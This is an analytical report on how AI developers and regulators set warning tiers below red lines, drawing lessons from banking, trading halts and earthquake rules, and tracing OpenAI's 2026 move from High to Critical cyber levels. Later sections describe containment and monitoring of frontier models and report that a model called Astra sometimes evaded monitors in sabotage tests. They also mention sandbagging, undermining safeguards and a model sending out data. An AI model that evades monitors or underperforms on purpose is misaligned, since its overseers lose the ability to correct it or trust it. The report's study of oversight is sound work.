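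Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, also found signs of the effect in the United States. They built a mathematical model of a market with and without a halt, then checked its predictions against S&P 500 futures data from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a trigger, volatility and trading rose and sharp falls became more likely. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares that had their own price ceilings. On one measure, the pull of those ceilings was six times as strong when the market index was within 3% of a market-wide halt.

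The exchanges disagree. The MWCB Working Group notes that the index fell by 6.07% on 11 March 2020 without reaching the 7% threshold, and by 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. WFE, the exchanges' international trade association, found that traders held back from aggressive selling just before the March 2020 halts. But three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, so there was very little time to observe how traders behaved as the index neared the threshold. The Working Group draws no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which would close the market for the day and has never been triggered.

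A magnet effect seems likely when the next level is close and its response is severe, but the evidence for it at the American 7% level is weaker. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* compared two classes of Chinese shares and found that the halts also delayed prices' response to new information. A scheme with closely spaced levels can therefore do some harm even if nobody rushes to trade before a halt.

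### Earthquakes that continue after the stop

Companies inject fluid underground to release gas from rock, use the earth's heat and dispose of waste water. The added pressure can cause earthquakes. Under a typical traffic-light rule, the company pumps as normal on green, changes how it pumps on amber and stops on red. The colour depends on the magnitude of the earthquakes that have already happened.

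Stopping injection does not remove the pressure, which can keep spreading through the rock. At Dallas/Fort Worth International Airport, for example, earthquakes linked to waste-water disposal continued after injection ended (Morton, 2018). Verdon and Bommer (2021) studied earthquakes caused by hydraulic fracturing, which uses high-pressure fluid to crack rock, and found that in a quarter of cases the largest earthquake came after pumping stopped. The biggest increase in magnitude was 1.6 units, but in most cases no increase occurred later than a few days after pumping stopped.

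The red light must therefore sit below the largest tolerable earthquake. In their study of Britain, Schultz, Baptie and colleagues describe it as the last point at which a company can stop without exceeding the risk tolerance. The red light is in effect a warning tier that requires the company to stop, while the red line is the earthquake that the community will not accept. To set the red light, they simulated the earthquakes that might follow a stop and estimated the resulting nuisance and damage.

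A simplified calculation shows why the gap has to be large. As a rule of thumb, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, so for every 100 earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more, about ten reach magnitude 3 and one reaches magnitude 4. If a town will not accept magnitude 4, and the company stops at the first earthquake of magnitude 2 or more, that earthquake has a 1% chance of being magnitude 4 or more, in which case the red light comes too late.

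The company then has to allow for earthquakes after the stop. If the largest earthquake comes after the stop in a quarter of cases, and every earthquake is equally likely to be the largest, then about a quarter of all earthquakes happen after the stop, or one for every three before it. The company should therefore expect, on average, another third of an earthquake of magnitude 2 or more, which raises the total chance of magnitude 4 by about 0.3 percentage points, to about 1.3%. With a red light at magnitude 3, both parts of the risk would be ten times as large, making the total about 13%.

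Verdon and Bommer likewise conclude that the red light may need to sit as much as two units below the level to be avoided. In the calculation, most of the risk comes from a sudden jump past the red light, and less from growth after the stop. A faster shutdown would not reduce the risk of a jump, which would require a lower threshold or another indicator that rises before the earthquakes do.

The right threshold also depends on how many people live nearby. Schultz, Beroza and Ellsworth, in *A risk-based approach for managing hydraulic fracturing–induced seismicity*, simulated nuisance and damage across the Eagle Ford shale, a gas and oil field in southern Texas. For each place, they calculated the magnitude that would have the same impact on people. The red-light threshold was magnitude 2.0 in some places and 5.0 in others, mainly because population differed. An earthquake of magnitude 5.0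 releases roughly 32,000 times as much energy as one of 2.0, so a single threshold for the whole field would have been far too strict in some areas or far too lax in others. Building quality and soil softness also matter, according to Stanford News (2020).

These studies show how to choose a threshold, but they rely largely on simulation and do not show that traffic-light systems have reduced damage. Over several years from 2014, six earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 triggered the red light in British Columbia and Alberta, some of them without an amber light first. In Britain, public concern about earthquakes ended hydraulic fracturing, so a company can stay within a technical limit and still lose permission to operate.

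### Features that carry over to AI

The clearest lesson for AI developers comes from banking, where American regulators had early indicators and compulsory responses in separate systems. A tier needs both. Capability tests can provide the early indicator because developers can run them before anyone uses the model. Counts of actual harm, like bank capital, change only after the damage has begun. But an early test result is no better than a watch list if it leads only to a discussion. At a minimum, the developer should attach a small compulsory step to it, such as starting work on a safeguard by a fixed date.

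The trading halts are another reason to keep early responses brief and easy to reverse, because traders have little reason to rush to trade before a halt that lasts only 15 minutes. People at an AI company may also react to a tier before they reach it. For example, if the next tier would block a release for six months, a team has a motive to release its model just before the test. A milder response would weaken that motive, and so would requiring a recent test before any release. Reacting early can also help, as with the banks that held extra capital to avoid the lower categories.

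Coordination also helped the exchanges. An American halt applies to every share at once, so nobody gains by continuing to trade elsewhere. The futures exchange was a partial exception in March 2020, because it halted trading manually about a minute after each trigger, and about 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime. An AI developer that pauses alone lacks this protection, and its competitors may use the time to overtake it. The exchanges also rehearse their halts in industry-wide tests four times a year, and an AI developer can still rehearse its own response.

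Pauses also work differently in each setting. In a market, time alone may help, because buyers return and news arrives. Underground, the pressure eventually spreads out and falls. An AI model is just as capable after a three-month pause as before it, so the pause reduces the risk only if the developer uses it to improve the safeguards.

AI developers also have much less experience to learn from. GAO could study 295 bank failures, and the exchanges could revise their thresholds after each disappointment, though they still took 24 years to reach the present levels. The most serious AI risks may not allow a second attempt, and there are only a few leading developers, whose models and tests change every few months. Developers can therefore use the industrial record to help design their tiers, but not to set the numerical thresholds. The record also includes no case in which tiers prevented a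 catastrophe, partly because such a case would be very hard to recognise.

One method from the earthquake rules does transfer to AI developers. A developer that works backwards from the harm it will not accept should also subtract any harm that could still occur after the order to stop. Suppose a company decides that its agents must never cause more than £900,000 in losses in one incident. If losses typically triple after the decision to stop, by the time the last agent is off and the last payment has cleared, the company must decide to stop at £300,000. For some harms, such as the theft of a model's weights, no such figure exists, and the developer has to act before the harm begins.

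## How do AI developers and regulators grade the levels below their red lines?

Most leading AI developers publish a framework that grades their models by dangerous capability, usually with one or two levels for each risk. Google DeepMind and Shanghai AI Laboratory each have an early-warning level below a more serious one. At OpenAI and Anthropic, safeguards first become compulsory at the lower level. These safeguards take months to build, so the companies have to start on them before any model reaches that level.

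METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what these frameworks share, including a timetable for testing models and a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the company can put safeguards in place. The frameworks differ more in what happens before that point.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) lists three risks that the company tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at Critical could open up new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

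For cyberattacks, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working on a larger scale. It might automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at the Critical level, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

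Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. It is supposed to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. Critical is therefore close to a red line, but the company can cross it once it has decided which safeguards are enough.

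At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leadership can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. This arrangement is weaker than the one NIST advises, in which people with no financial or reputational stake decide whether to go ahead.

The High level gives developers little advance warning of the risks at that level, because the safeguards have to be ready when a model that has reached it goes on sale. It gives some warning of Critical, because a company with a High model knows which level comes next. The company's work on protecting the model from theft will also be useful at Critical. But the duties at High concern the risks at High, so a team could meet all of them without starting on the safeguards for Critical.

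OpenAI also studies a list of "research categories" that it does not yet count as tracked risks, including long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, and undermining safeguards. To be tracked, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The list resembles the bank regulators' watch lists, since an entry prompts research but does not oblige anyone to add a safeguard. Requiring a risk to be measurable is understandable, but it could keep a serious risk off the tracked list because nobody has a good test for it.

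Another provision lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Even so, the requirements can change with what competitors do, which makes them less fixed than the levels on a river gauge.

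OpenAI was still applying these levels in September 2026, but eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August that the company was preparing a new version. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required, which gives a developer a financial reason to want its models to stay in a lower tier.

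### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to pair each capability threshold with a numbered standard of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, mostly replaced these pairs with a duty to make a strong argument that the risk is low.

The policy still has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons that might cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help a more capable group, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, to create novel weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. OpenAI separates its two levels in nearly the same way. Its High level covers models that could help novices create known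 biological and chemical threats. Its Critical level covers models that could help experts create new ones, or that can carry out the whole process through laboratory equipment without human intervention.

At CB-1, Anthropic applies the safeguards of its old third level, ASL-3, which protect against misuse and theft of the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expects CB-1 to cover essentially all of the company's future models. If so, it would be a minimum standard and could not serve as a warning about a particular model. CB-2 has no numbered safeguard level, so Anthropic has to argue that the risk is acceptable given whatever safeguards it has by then.

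thezvi objects that this leaves the company free to do as it likes. The old levels tied Anthropic's hands, because it had to provide the promised safeguards or admit that it hadn't. Under the new policy, Anthropic makes the argument and also decides whether the argument is good enough, and a company that badly wants to release a model can usually persuade itself. He also says there is no gate that a model must pass before release. This last criticism seems overstated, since he himself lists the chief executive, the board and other senior figures as able to veto major advances in capability.

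Anthropic argues that a developer that pauses alone may make the world less safe if less careful developers carry on. Its policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. There is also a reasonable case for relying on arguments rather than fixed levels, because an argument can address an unforeseen weakness in a test or safeguard. But this means outsiders can no longer predict what Anthropic will do when a model reaches CB-2.

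Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which thezvi considers too slow when new models appear about every two months. If a dangerous capability doubled every four months, it would grow 2.8 times in six months, enough to pass through a tier that started halfway to a red line. But Anthropic must also update its analysis when it releases a significantly different model, or within 30 days of realising that an internal model makes an update necessary. The capability would grow by only about 19% in 30 days. These updates are therefore more useful as a warning than the regular report, as long as Anthropic notices promptly when one is due.

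### Two schemes with a real warning level

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to following the rule for placing a warning tier. The September 2025 version defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a severe risk without further safeguards. A model reaches the only such level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. "Expected harm" combines likelihood and severity, so this threshold is closer to a statement of risk than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

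Below the critical level, DeepMind sets an alert threshold on its early-warning tests. The alert is supposed to come early enough that a model will not reach the critical level before the next round of testing. If faster progress makes the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level too small, DeepMind may test more often or move the alert threshold.

The gap needed between the alert threshold and the critical level depends on how often the company tests. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of further training. If a dangerous capability grew in proportion to effective compute, it could increase sixfold between tests. The alert threshold would then have to be about 17% of the critical level,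 and lower still to allow time to install safeguards. Capabilities do not grow in such a simple proportion, so this figure is only illustrative.

When a model sets off the alert, DeepMind draws up a response plan. At the critical level, DeepMind requires stronger security against theft, and a governance body must approve a safety case before general release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The alert starts work before the critical level, as a warning tier should. But the company writes the plan after the alert, when it may be under pressure to release the model. Having most of the plan ready beforehand would be safer.

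Shanghai AI Laboratory published its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. The framework sets two lines for each risk. The yellow line is an early-warning indicator and the red line is an intolerable threshold, and together they divide the scale into three zones. In the green zone, a developer may deploy a model routinely and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer has to strengthen its safeguards and control the deployment. In the red zone, it suspends development, deployment or both.

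Biological and chemical risks follow the same pattern, so a model that gave worrying help with weapons but stayed below the intolerable level would be in the yellow zone. The assessment considers the deployment environment and the likely source of the threat as well as the model's capability, which makes the zones better measures of risk than a test score. But the assessor has more to judge, and a model's zone could change when someone deploys it in a new setting.

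The yellow zone is like the "restrict" tier at the imaginary customer-service company, because it changes how people may use the model while the activity continues. This similarity doesn't show whether the yellow zone starts early enough.

| Developer and risk | Lower level | Response | Upper level | Response | Is the lower level a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyberattacks | High: removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks | Safeguards before deployment | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks from a general goal | Safeguards during development; halt until OpenAI has specified them | Only loosely, for Critical |
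| Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons | CB-1: helps people with basic training make and use known weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | CB-2: helps stronger teams create novel weapons | A strong argument that the risk is low | No, if nearly every new model has reached it |
| Google DeepMind, weapons of mass destruction | Alert threshold on early-warning tests | A response plan | Critical Capability Level: additional expected harm on a severe scale | Stronger security and an approved safety case | Yes |
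| Shanghai AI Laboratory, biological and chemical risks | Yellow line | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Red line | Suspension of development, deployment or both | Yes |

### How much risk the frameworks accept

None of these levels specifies how likely a harm can be and still be tolerated, whereas British nuclear regulators use a figure of 1 in 10,000 a year. OpenAI defines how bad an outcome must be to count as severe harm, but a tolerance also needs a likelihood, and the phrase "sufficiently minimized" does not give one.

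Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found the same gap across the industry. They scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria that follow the framework by Campos and colleagues. For each score, they recorded the relevant passage, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so that others can check their judgement.

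Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company, including OpenAI, scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. The companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. If a company does not state its tolerance, outsiders can infer how much risk it accepts only from the safeguards it chooses, and they have difficulty noticing if it later accepts more.

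Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion. If one company scored 80% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scored 10% and 80%, each would average 45% but the ceiling would be 80%. The ceiling for the 12 real companies is 54%, three times their median score.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
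|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The ceiling is highest for governance, where companies can copy practices from older industries. For example, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer is 0%, while Anthropic scores 75%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, although a company could appoint an auditor without any advance in AI science. Risk analysis, which includes setting a tolerance, has the lowest ceiling, perhaps because the methods are still immature. No company has set a good example on tolerance for the others to copy.

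The assessment measures what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The scorers checked whether a commitment existed but did not measure its quality, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Several of them, including Campos, also helped write the framework that supplied the criteria, so the scores partly measure how closely a company follows one organisation's view of good risk management. This matters less for the tolerance result, because NIST also wants organisations to state how much risk they accept, as do Koessler and colleagues.

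Most companies use discretionary wording, such as "may consider", for serious steps like a pause, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Several also measure their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks currently work better as tools for companies to improve their own practice than as promises that outsiders can enforce.

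### Tiers and margins in the EU Code

Regulators have started to rely on these frameworks anyway. The EU AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, which could have wide effects. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a developer can show that it complies by signing the July 2025 Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets its criteria.

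The Code's safety chapter is the closest thing to a legal requirement for several tiers. For each systemic risk, signatories must define tiers in terms of what a model can do, and they may add other measures, such as risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. If tiers do not suit a risk, signatories may use other acceptance criteria but must justify them.

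The requirement for an unreached tier keeps a threshold ahead of the model. One of OpenAI's models, for example, has now reached Critical, the higher of the company's two cyber levels. A signatory with only those two levels would have to define a further tier or justify some other criterion. The requirement is sensible because a scheme gives no further warning after a model passes its last threshold, but it would be less useful if a developer responded by adding a tier that no model was likely to reach for years.

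The signatory must also include a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for later improvements in the model, tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, and safeguards that people may get around. The Code doesn't specify the margin's size, so a developer has to estimate it, for example from how much its past tests have understated its models' capabilities.

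The Code also requires a signatory to estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, with the assumptions behind it. This is very close to the warning time, and the developer can compare it with its response time. Suppose a developer expects to reach the next tier in four to twelve months, and its safeguards take eight months to install. Even if it starts installing them now, a model could reach the tier four months before they are ready, so the developer may also have to slow its work on the model.

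Between full evaluations, the developer runs lighter tests at trigger points set in advance, for instance after a given amount of training compute. If it finds a risk unacceptable, or can foresee that it soon will be, it must take appropriate measures, which may include withholding or withdrawing the model. The scheme works as a warning system because the developer must act when it foresees a breach, not only when the risk reaches the threshold. But the developer sets the tiers and the margin and makes the forecast, so how well the scheme works depends largely on how closely the AI Office examines those choices.

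### What California requires developers to publish

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), which took effect in January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a framework, follow it, and explain how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law allows but does not require several tiers of threshold, and it does not specify a level of risk or a margin.

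The developer must also describe how it chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risk from models it uses internally. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This addresses one of the complaints by Stelling and colleagues, who found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, though companies can still loosen their thresholds.

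A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to make vague promises. A company that promises to stop at a stated test score could be fined if it continues, but it would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise to "consider appropriate measures". thezvi suggests this may be why Anthropic calls some of its aims "public goals" instead of commitments. A legal minimum for how specific a threshold must be would weaken the incentive to be vague.

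California law also defines catastrophe more broadly than OpenAI does. A single incident can qualify if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework concerns harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company that set its risk levels only for harm on OpenAI's scale could overlook a model capable of causing a catastrophe as California defines it.

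In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it describes as an explanation of how its practices match California's law and the EU Code (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. This division is reasonable, but readers now have to check which document contains a promise before they can tell whether a regulator could enforce it.

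### OpenAI's reviews between stages

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate controls for research, internal deployment and external deployment. These controls determine where the company may use a model while it is still learning what the model can do, which capability levels do not determine. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release if the evidence is not good enough, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document by 日本時事新聞.

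During research, OpenAI relies on containment and monitoring rather than trusting the model's training to make it behave. Frontier models train in isolated environments without internet access, and the company has groups of its strongest models look for ways out. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and stops the work. A central control system can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if the researcher forgot to build a stop function into the program. Output also stops if the control system fails.

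OpenAI says it is strictest at this stage because the models have not finished their safety training, they take huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually, and some experiments are larger than ordinary use. In one case, the company put 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem.

In internal deployment, OpenAI employees use the model for real work outside the isolated environment. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, which OpenAI regards as a major change in risk. Before this stage, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security limits and how easy it is to monitor. OpenAI also replays records of past programming work to see how the model would behave. By default, staff who use the model for programming must have an automatic reviewer, which sends risky actions back to them.

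Public release brings many more users, some of whom will try to cause harm. OpenAI runs further tests, publishes the results, and has outsiders test its most capable models. It also re-examines the warnings its monitors raised during internal use. After release, investigators search across accounts for signs of misuse that checking one conversation would miss.

These stages are tiers of exposure rather than capability, because keeping a model in an isolated environment does not make it less capable. They are useful as a warning because OpenAI can learn from one stage before moving to the next. For instance, if a model tries to send out confidential data while only employees are using it, OpenAI can repair the fault or hold back the release. Internal use still carries risk, however, because the model already has access to the systems that OpenAI uses to build and monitor its models.

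The stages also fill a gap in the capability levels. The High level requires safeguards before deployment, while OpenAI now applies containment and monitoring to frontier models from the start of training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further, arguing that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and feedback. The company hopes to develop this documentation into full safety cases but calls them an "aspirational north star", because the behaviour of AI models is harder to predict than that of aircraft or reactors.

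### A limit that rises with the safeguards

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed something similar for the whole industry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

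Altman and Brockman's argument for a limit applies even to a perfectly aligned system, one that behaves as its developers intended, because people might not be able to control it if they could no longer understand it. They add that a company that takes more care than its competitors is currently at a disadvantage, and that OpenAI makes serious decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards. A shared threshold would apply to every company at once, like a stock exchange's trading halt.

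For the first threshold, they suggest requiring developers to demonstrate monitorability, which is how easily people or other programs can detect what a model is doing. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat while reasoning is easier to monitor than one that cheats without writing anything. OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If that continues, the test will be harder for more capable models to pass, which is the kind of pairing Campos and colleagues recommend.

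To measure capability, OpenAI favours perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct pieces of a text probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pN, then:

perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pN)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives four correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 4, and the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

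Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for shared measures of progress a week earlier, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Infocom, a Greek technology outlet that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, says he also acknowledges serious problems with using perplexity as a measure, because it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

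Perplexity is hard to compare across models, partly because they divide text differently. A model that treats "unhappiness" as a single piece and gives it a probability of 1/64 has a perplexity of 64 on that word. A model that splits the word into three pieces and gives each a probability of 1/4 also gives the whole word a probability of 1/64, but its perplexity is 4. Developers could correct for this by measuring uncertainty per letter, but they would still need to use the same test text and make sure that no model had seen it in training.

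The reasoning problem is harder to fix, because a company could make a model much more capable by teaching it to work through problems for longer, without changing its perplexity. The other tests would have to catch this. A limit "relative to people" also seems to need a perplexity that corresponds to human intelligence, and it is unclear what that would be. OpenAI has decided to publish its own progress on the measure, but Infocom notes that the figures come from the company's internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

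Infocom also notes that the proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a high-level idea and wrote that "the details will matter a lot". A few hours earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published his own proposals for legislation on the pace of AI development. The two leading companies therefore both want common rules, but they have not agreed on a threshold.

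A limit that can rise needs particular care over what counts as evidence for raising it. "Confidence" in safety techniques could grow just because nothing had gone wrong for a while, as it did at NASA while the shuttle's O-rings kept eroding. A safer rule would state in advance which monitoring test a developer has to pass, who runs it, and what result would lower the limit again.

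## How much time have AI developers' tiers given them?

OpenAI's two levels for cyberattacks, High and Critical, provide the clearest dated record, because its models have now reached both. OpenAI launched the first model that it treated as High on 5 February 2026. By 7 August, 183 days later, it could no longer rule out that an unreleased model called Astra was Critical. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical, and on 3 September it began releasing the model. Even with those 183 days, OpenAI had to pause some of its work to get ready.

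### The approach to High

OpenAI anticipated the High level some months before its models reached it. In November 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, was below High, but it expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". One reason was a rapid rise in scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden text. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The odds of success had doubled about three times in three months.

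OpenAI used this test and two others, one for each skill it had found in past cyberattacks that caused severe harm. A developer that relied on this test alone might have declared the next model, GPT-5.2-Codex, High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the model fell short of High because it did not work consistently enough.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three "canary" thresholds, the scores at which OpenAI can no longer rule out High. It completed 12 of 15 attacks on simulated networks at least once in 16 attempts, compared with eight for its predecessor. OpenAI considered these results necessary but not sufficient for High, partly because the simulated networks had no active defenders. Irregular, an outside security company, also found that the model could not solve any of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, its test of long attacks with many stages.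 OpenAI nevertheless applied the High safeguards as a precaution. (Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful and wrote that the model "hits" High, as Fortune (2026) reported.)

The canary thresholds gave OpenAI no extra time, because the model passed them at the same launch that needed the safeguards. The useful warning came from the November forecast and the rising scores. OpenAI says the safeguards took a "months-long" effort, so work must have started well before February. By the launch, OpenAI had trained the model to refuse harmful requests and set up a two-stage monitor for conversations. It also tracked each account's record and required frequent users of the riskiest functions to prove their identity.

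### From High to Critical

| Date in 2026 | Days since 5 February | Decision | Work paused or restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | 0 | OpenAI launches GPT-5.3-Codex with High safeguards | Riskiest cyber functions restricted |
| 7 August | 183 | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | Internal Astra work that does not meet new security standards |
| 18 August | 194 | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training | Its largest planned training run of this type and many Astra tasks still on hold |
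| 28 August | 204 | OpenAI restarts a large training run | Some smaller experiments still on hold |
| 1 September | 208 | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical | Some smaller experiments still on hold |
| 3 September | 210 | OpenAI begins releasing Astra | Most advanced cyber functions limited to selected testers |
| 20 September | 227 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Reinforcement learning and internal use |
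| 1 October | 238 | OpenAI resumes this work | Training has no internet access |

Between February and August, OpenAI extended its protections against misuse. In March, GPT-5.4 Thinking became the first general-purpose model with the High cyber safeguards, according to OpenAI. For GPT-5.6, the company added detectors that check a model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse. These measures mainly stop customers from misusing a released model, as the High level requires.

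A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI was less prepared for this. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reports that the company already monitored Astra's agents for risky actions but was still introducing isolated test environments, tighter network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. The company paused any Astra work that did not yet meet the new standards.

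Much of that work was still waiting on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that a "significant number" of Astra tasks remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. It also disclosed that OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on the work the company considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. The High level had apparently given OpenAI time to prepare for misuse by customers but had not led it to finish securing its own research.

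OpenAI's framework calls for halting development at Critical until the company has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI stopped only the work that fell below its new standards, and it restarted a large training run four days before it designated Astra as Critical. This is consistent with the framework if the new standards were good enough, but OpenAI both wrote the standards and judged whether it had met them.

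### The evidence for Critical

The strongest evidence that Astra was Critical came from OpenAI's own experts, who gave the model the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system and supervised it without offering ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took 29 hours to break out of a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Within 12 hours, it also found a way to take full control of the operating system.

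Irregular's results were less conclusive. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical requires working attacks on "many" hardened systems, and the expert tests covered only a few. OpenAI acted before the evidence was complete, as it had in February. This seems right, since waiting would have meant developing a possibly Critical model under weaker controls.

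By 1 September, OpenAI believed its safeguards were sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. New monitors could also interrupt a task if the model seemed to be acting without authorisation. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the company warned users these safeguards might stop legitimate work.

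OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that the monitor may miss misbehaviour or intervene only after the harm has happened, and that it cannot automatically pause some API conversations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. Astra therefore went on sale with stronger safeguards than its predecessor, but the monitoring is less reliable for Astra.

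### How to read the 183 days

The 183 days are the time between two of OpenAI's decisions, and its models may have gained the capabilities on other dates. The real gap was shorter if GPT-5.3-Codex was still below High in February, or if Astra became Critical before August. Astra could have become Critical earlier because OpenAI based its warning on evaluations from the previous few days. The gap was longer if Astra did not quite meet a strict reading of Critical.

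OpenAI's own scores are not enough to settle this, because the company changed its tests along the way. It retired the capture-the-flag exercises and another test that it had used for High, because the models had become too good at them. Irregular's CyScenarioBench offers a better comparison. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of its challenges in February, GPT-5.6 Sol later solved six of ten, and Astra solved nine of ten at least once. Astra's average success rate was lower, at 59%, but this is still a large increase.

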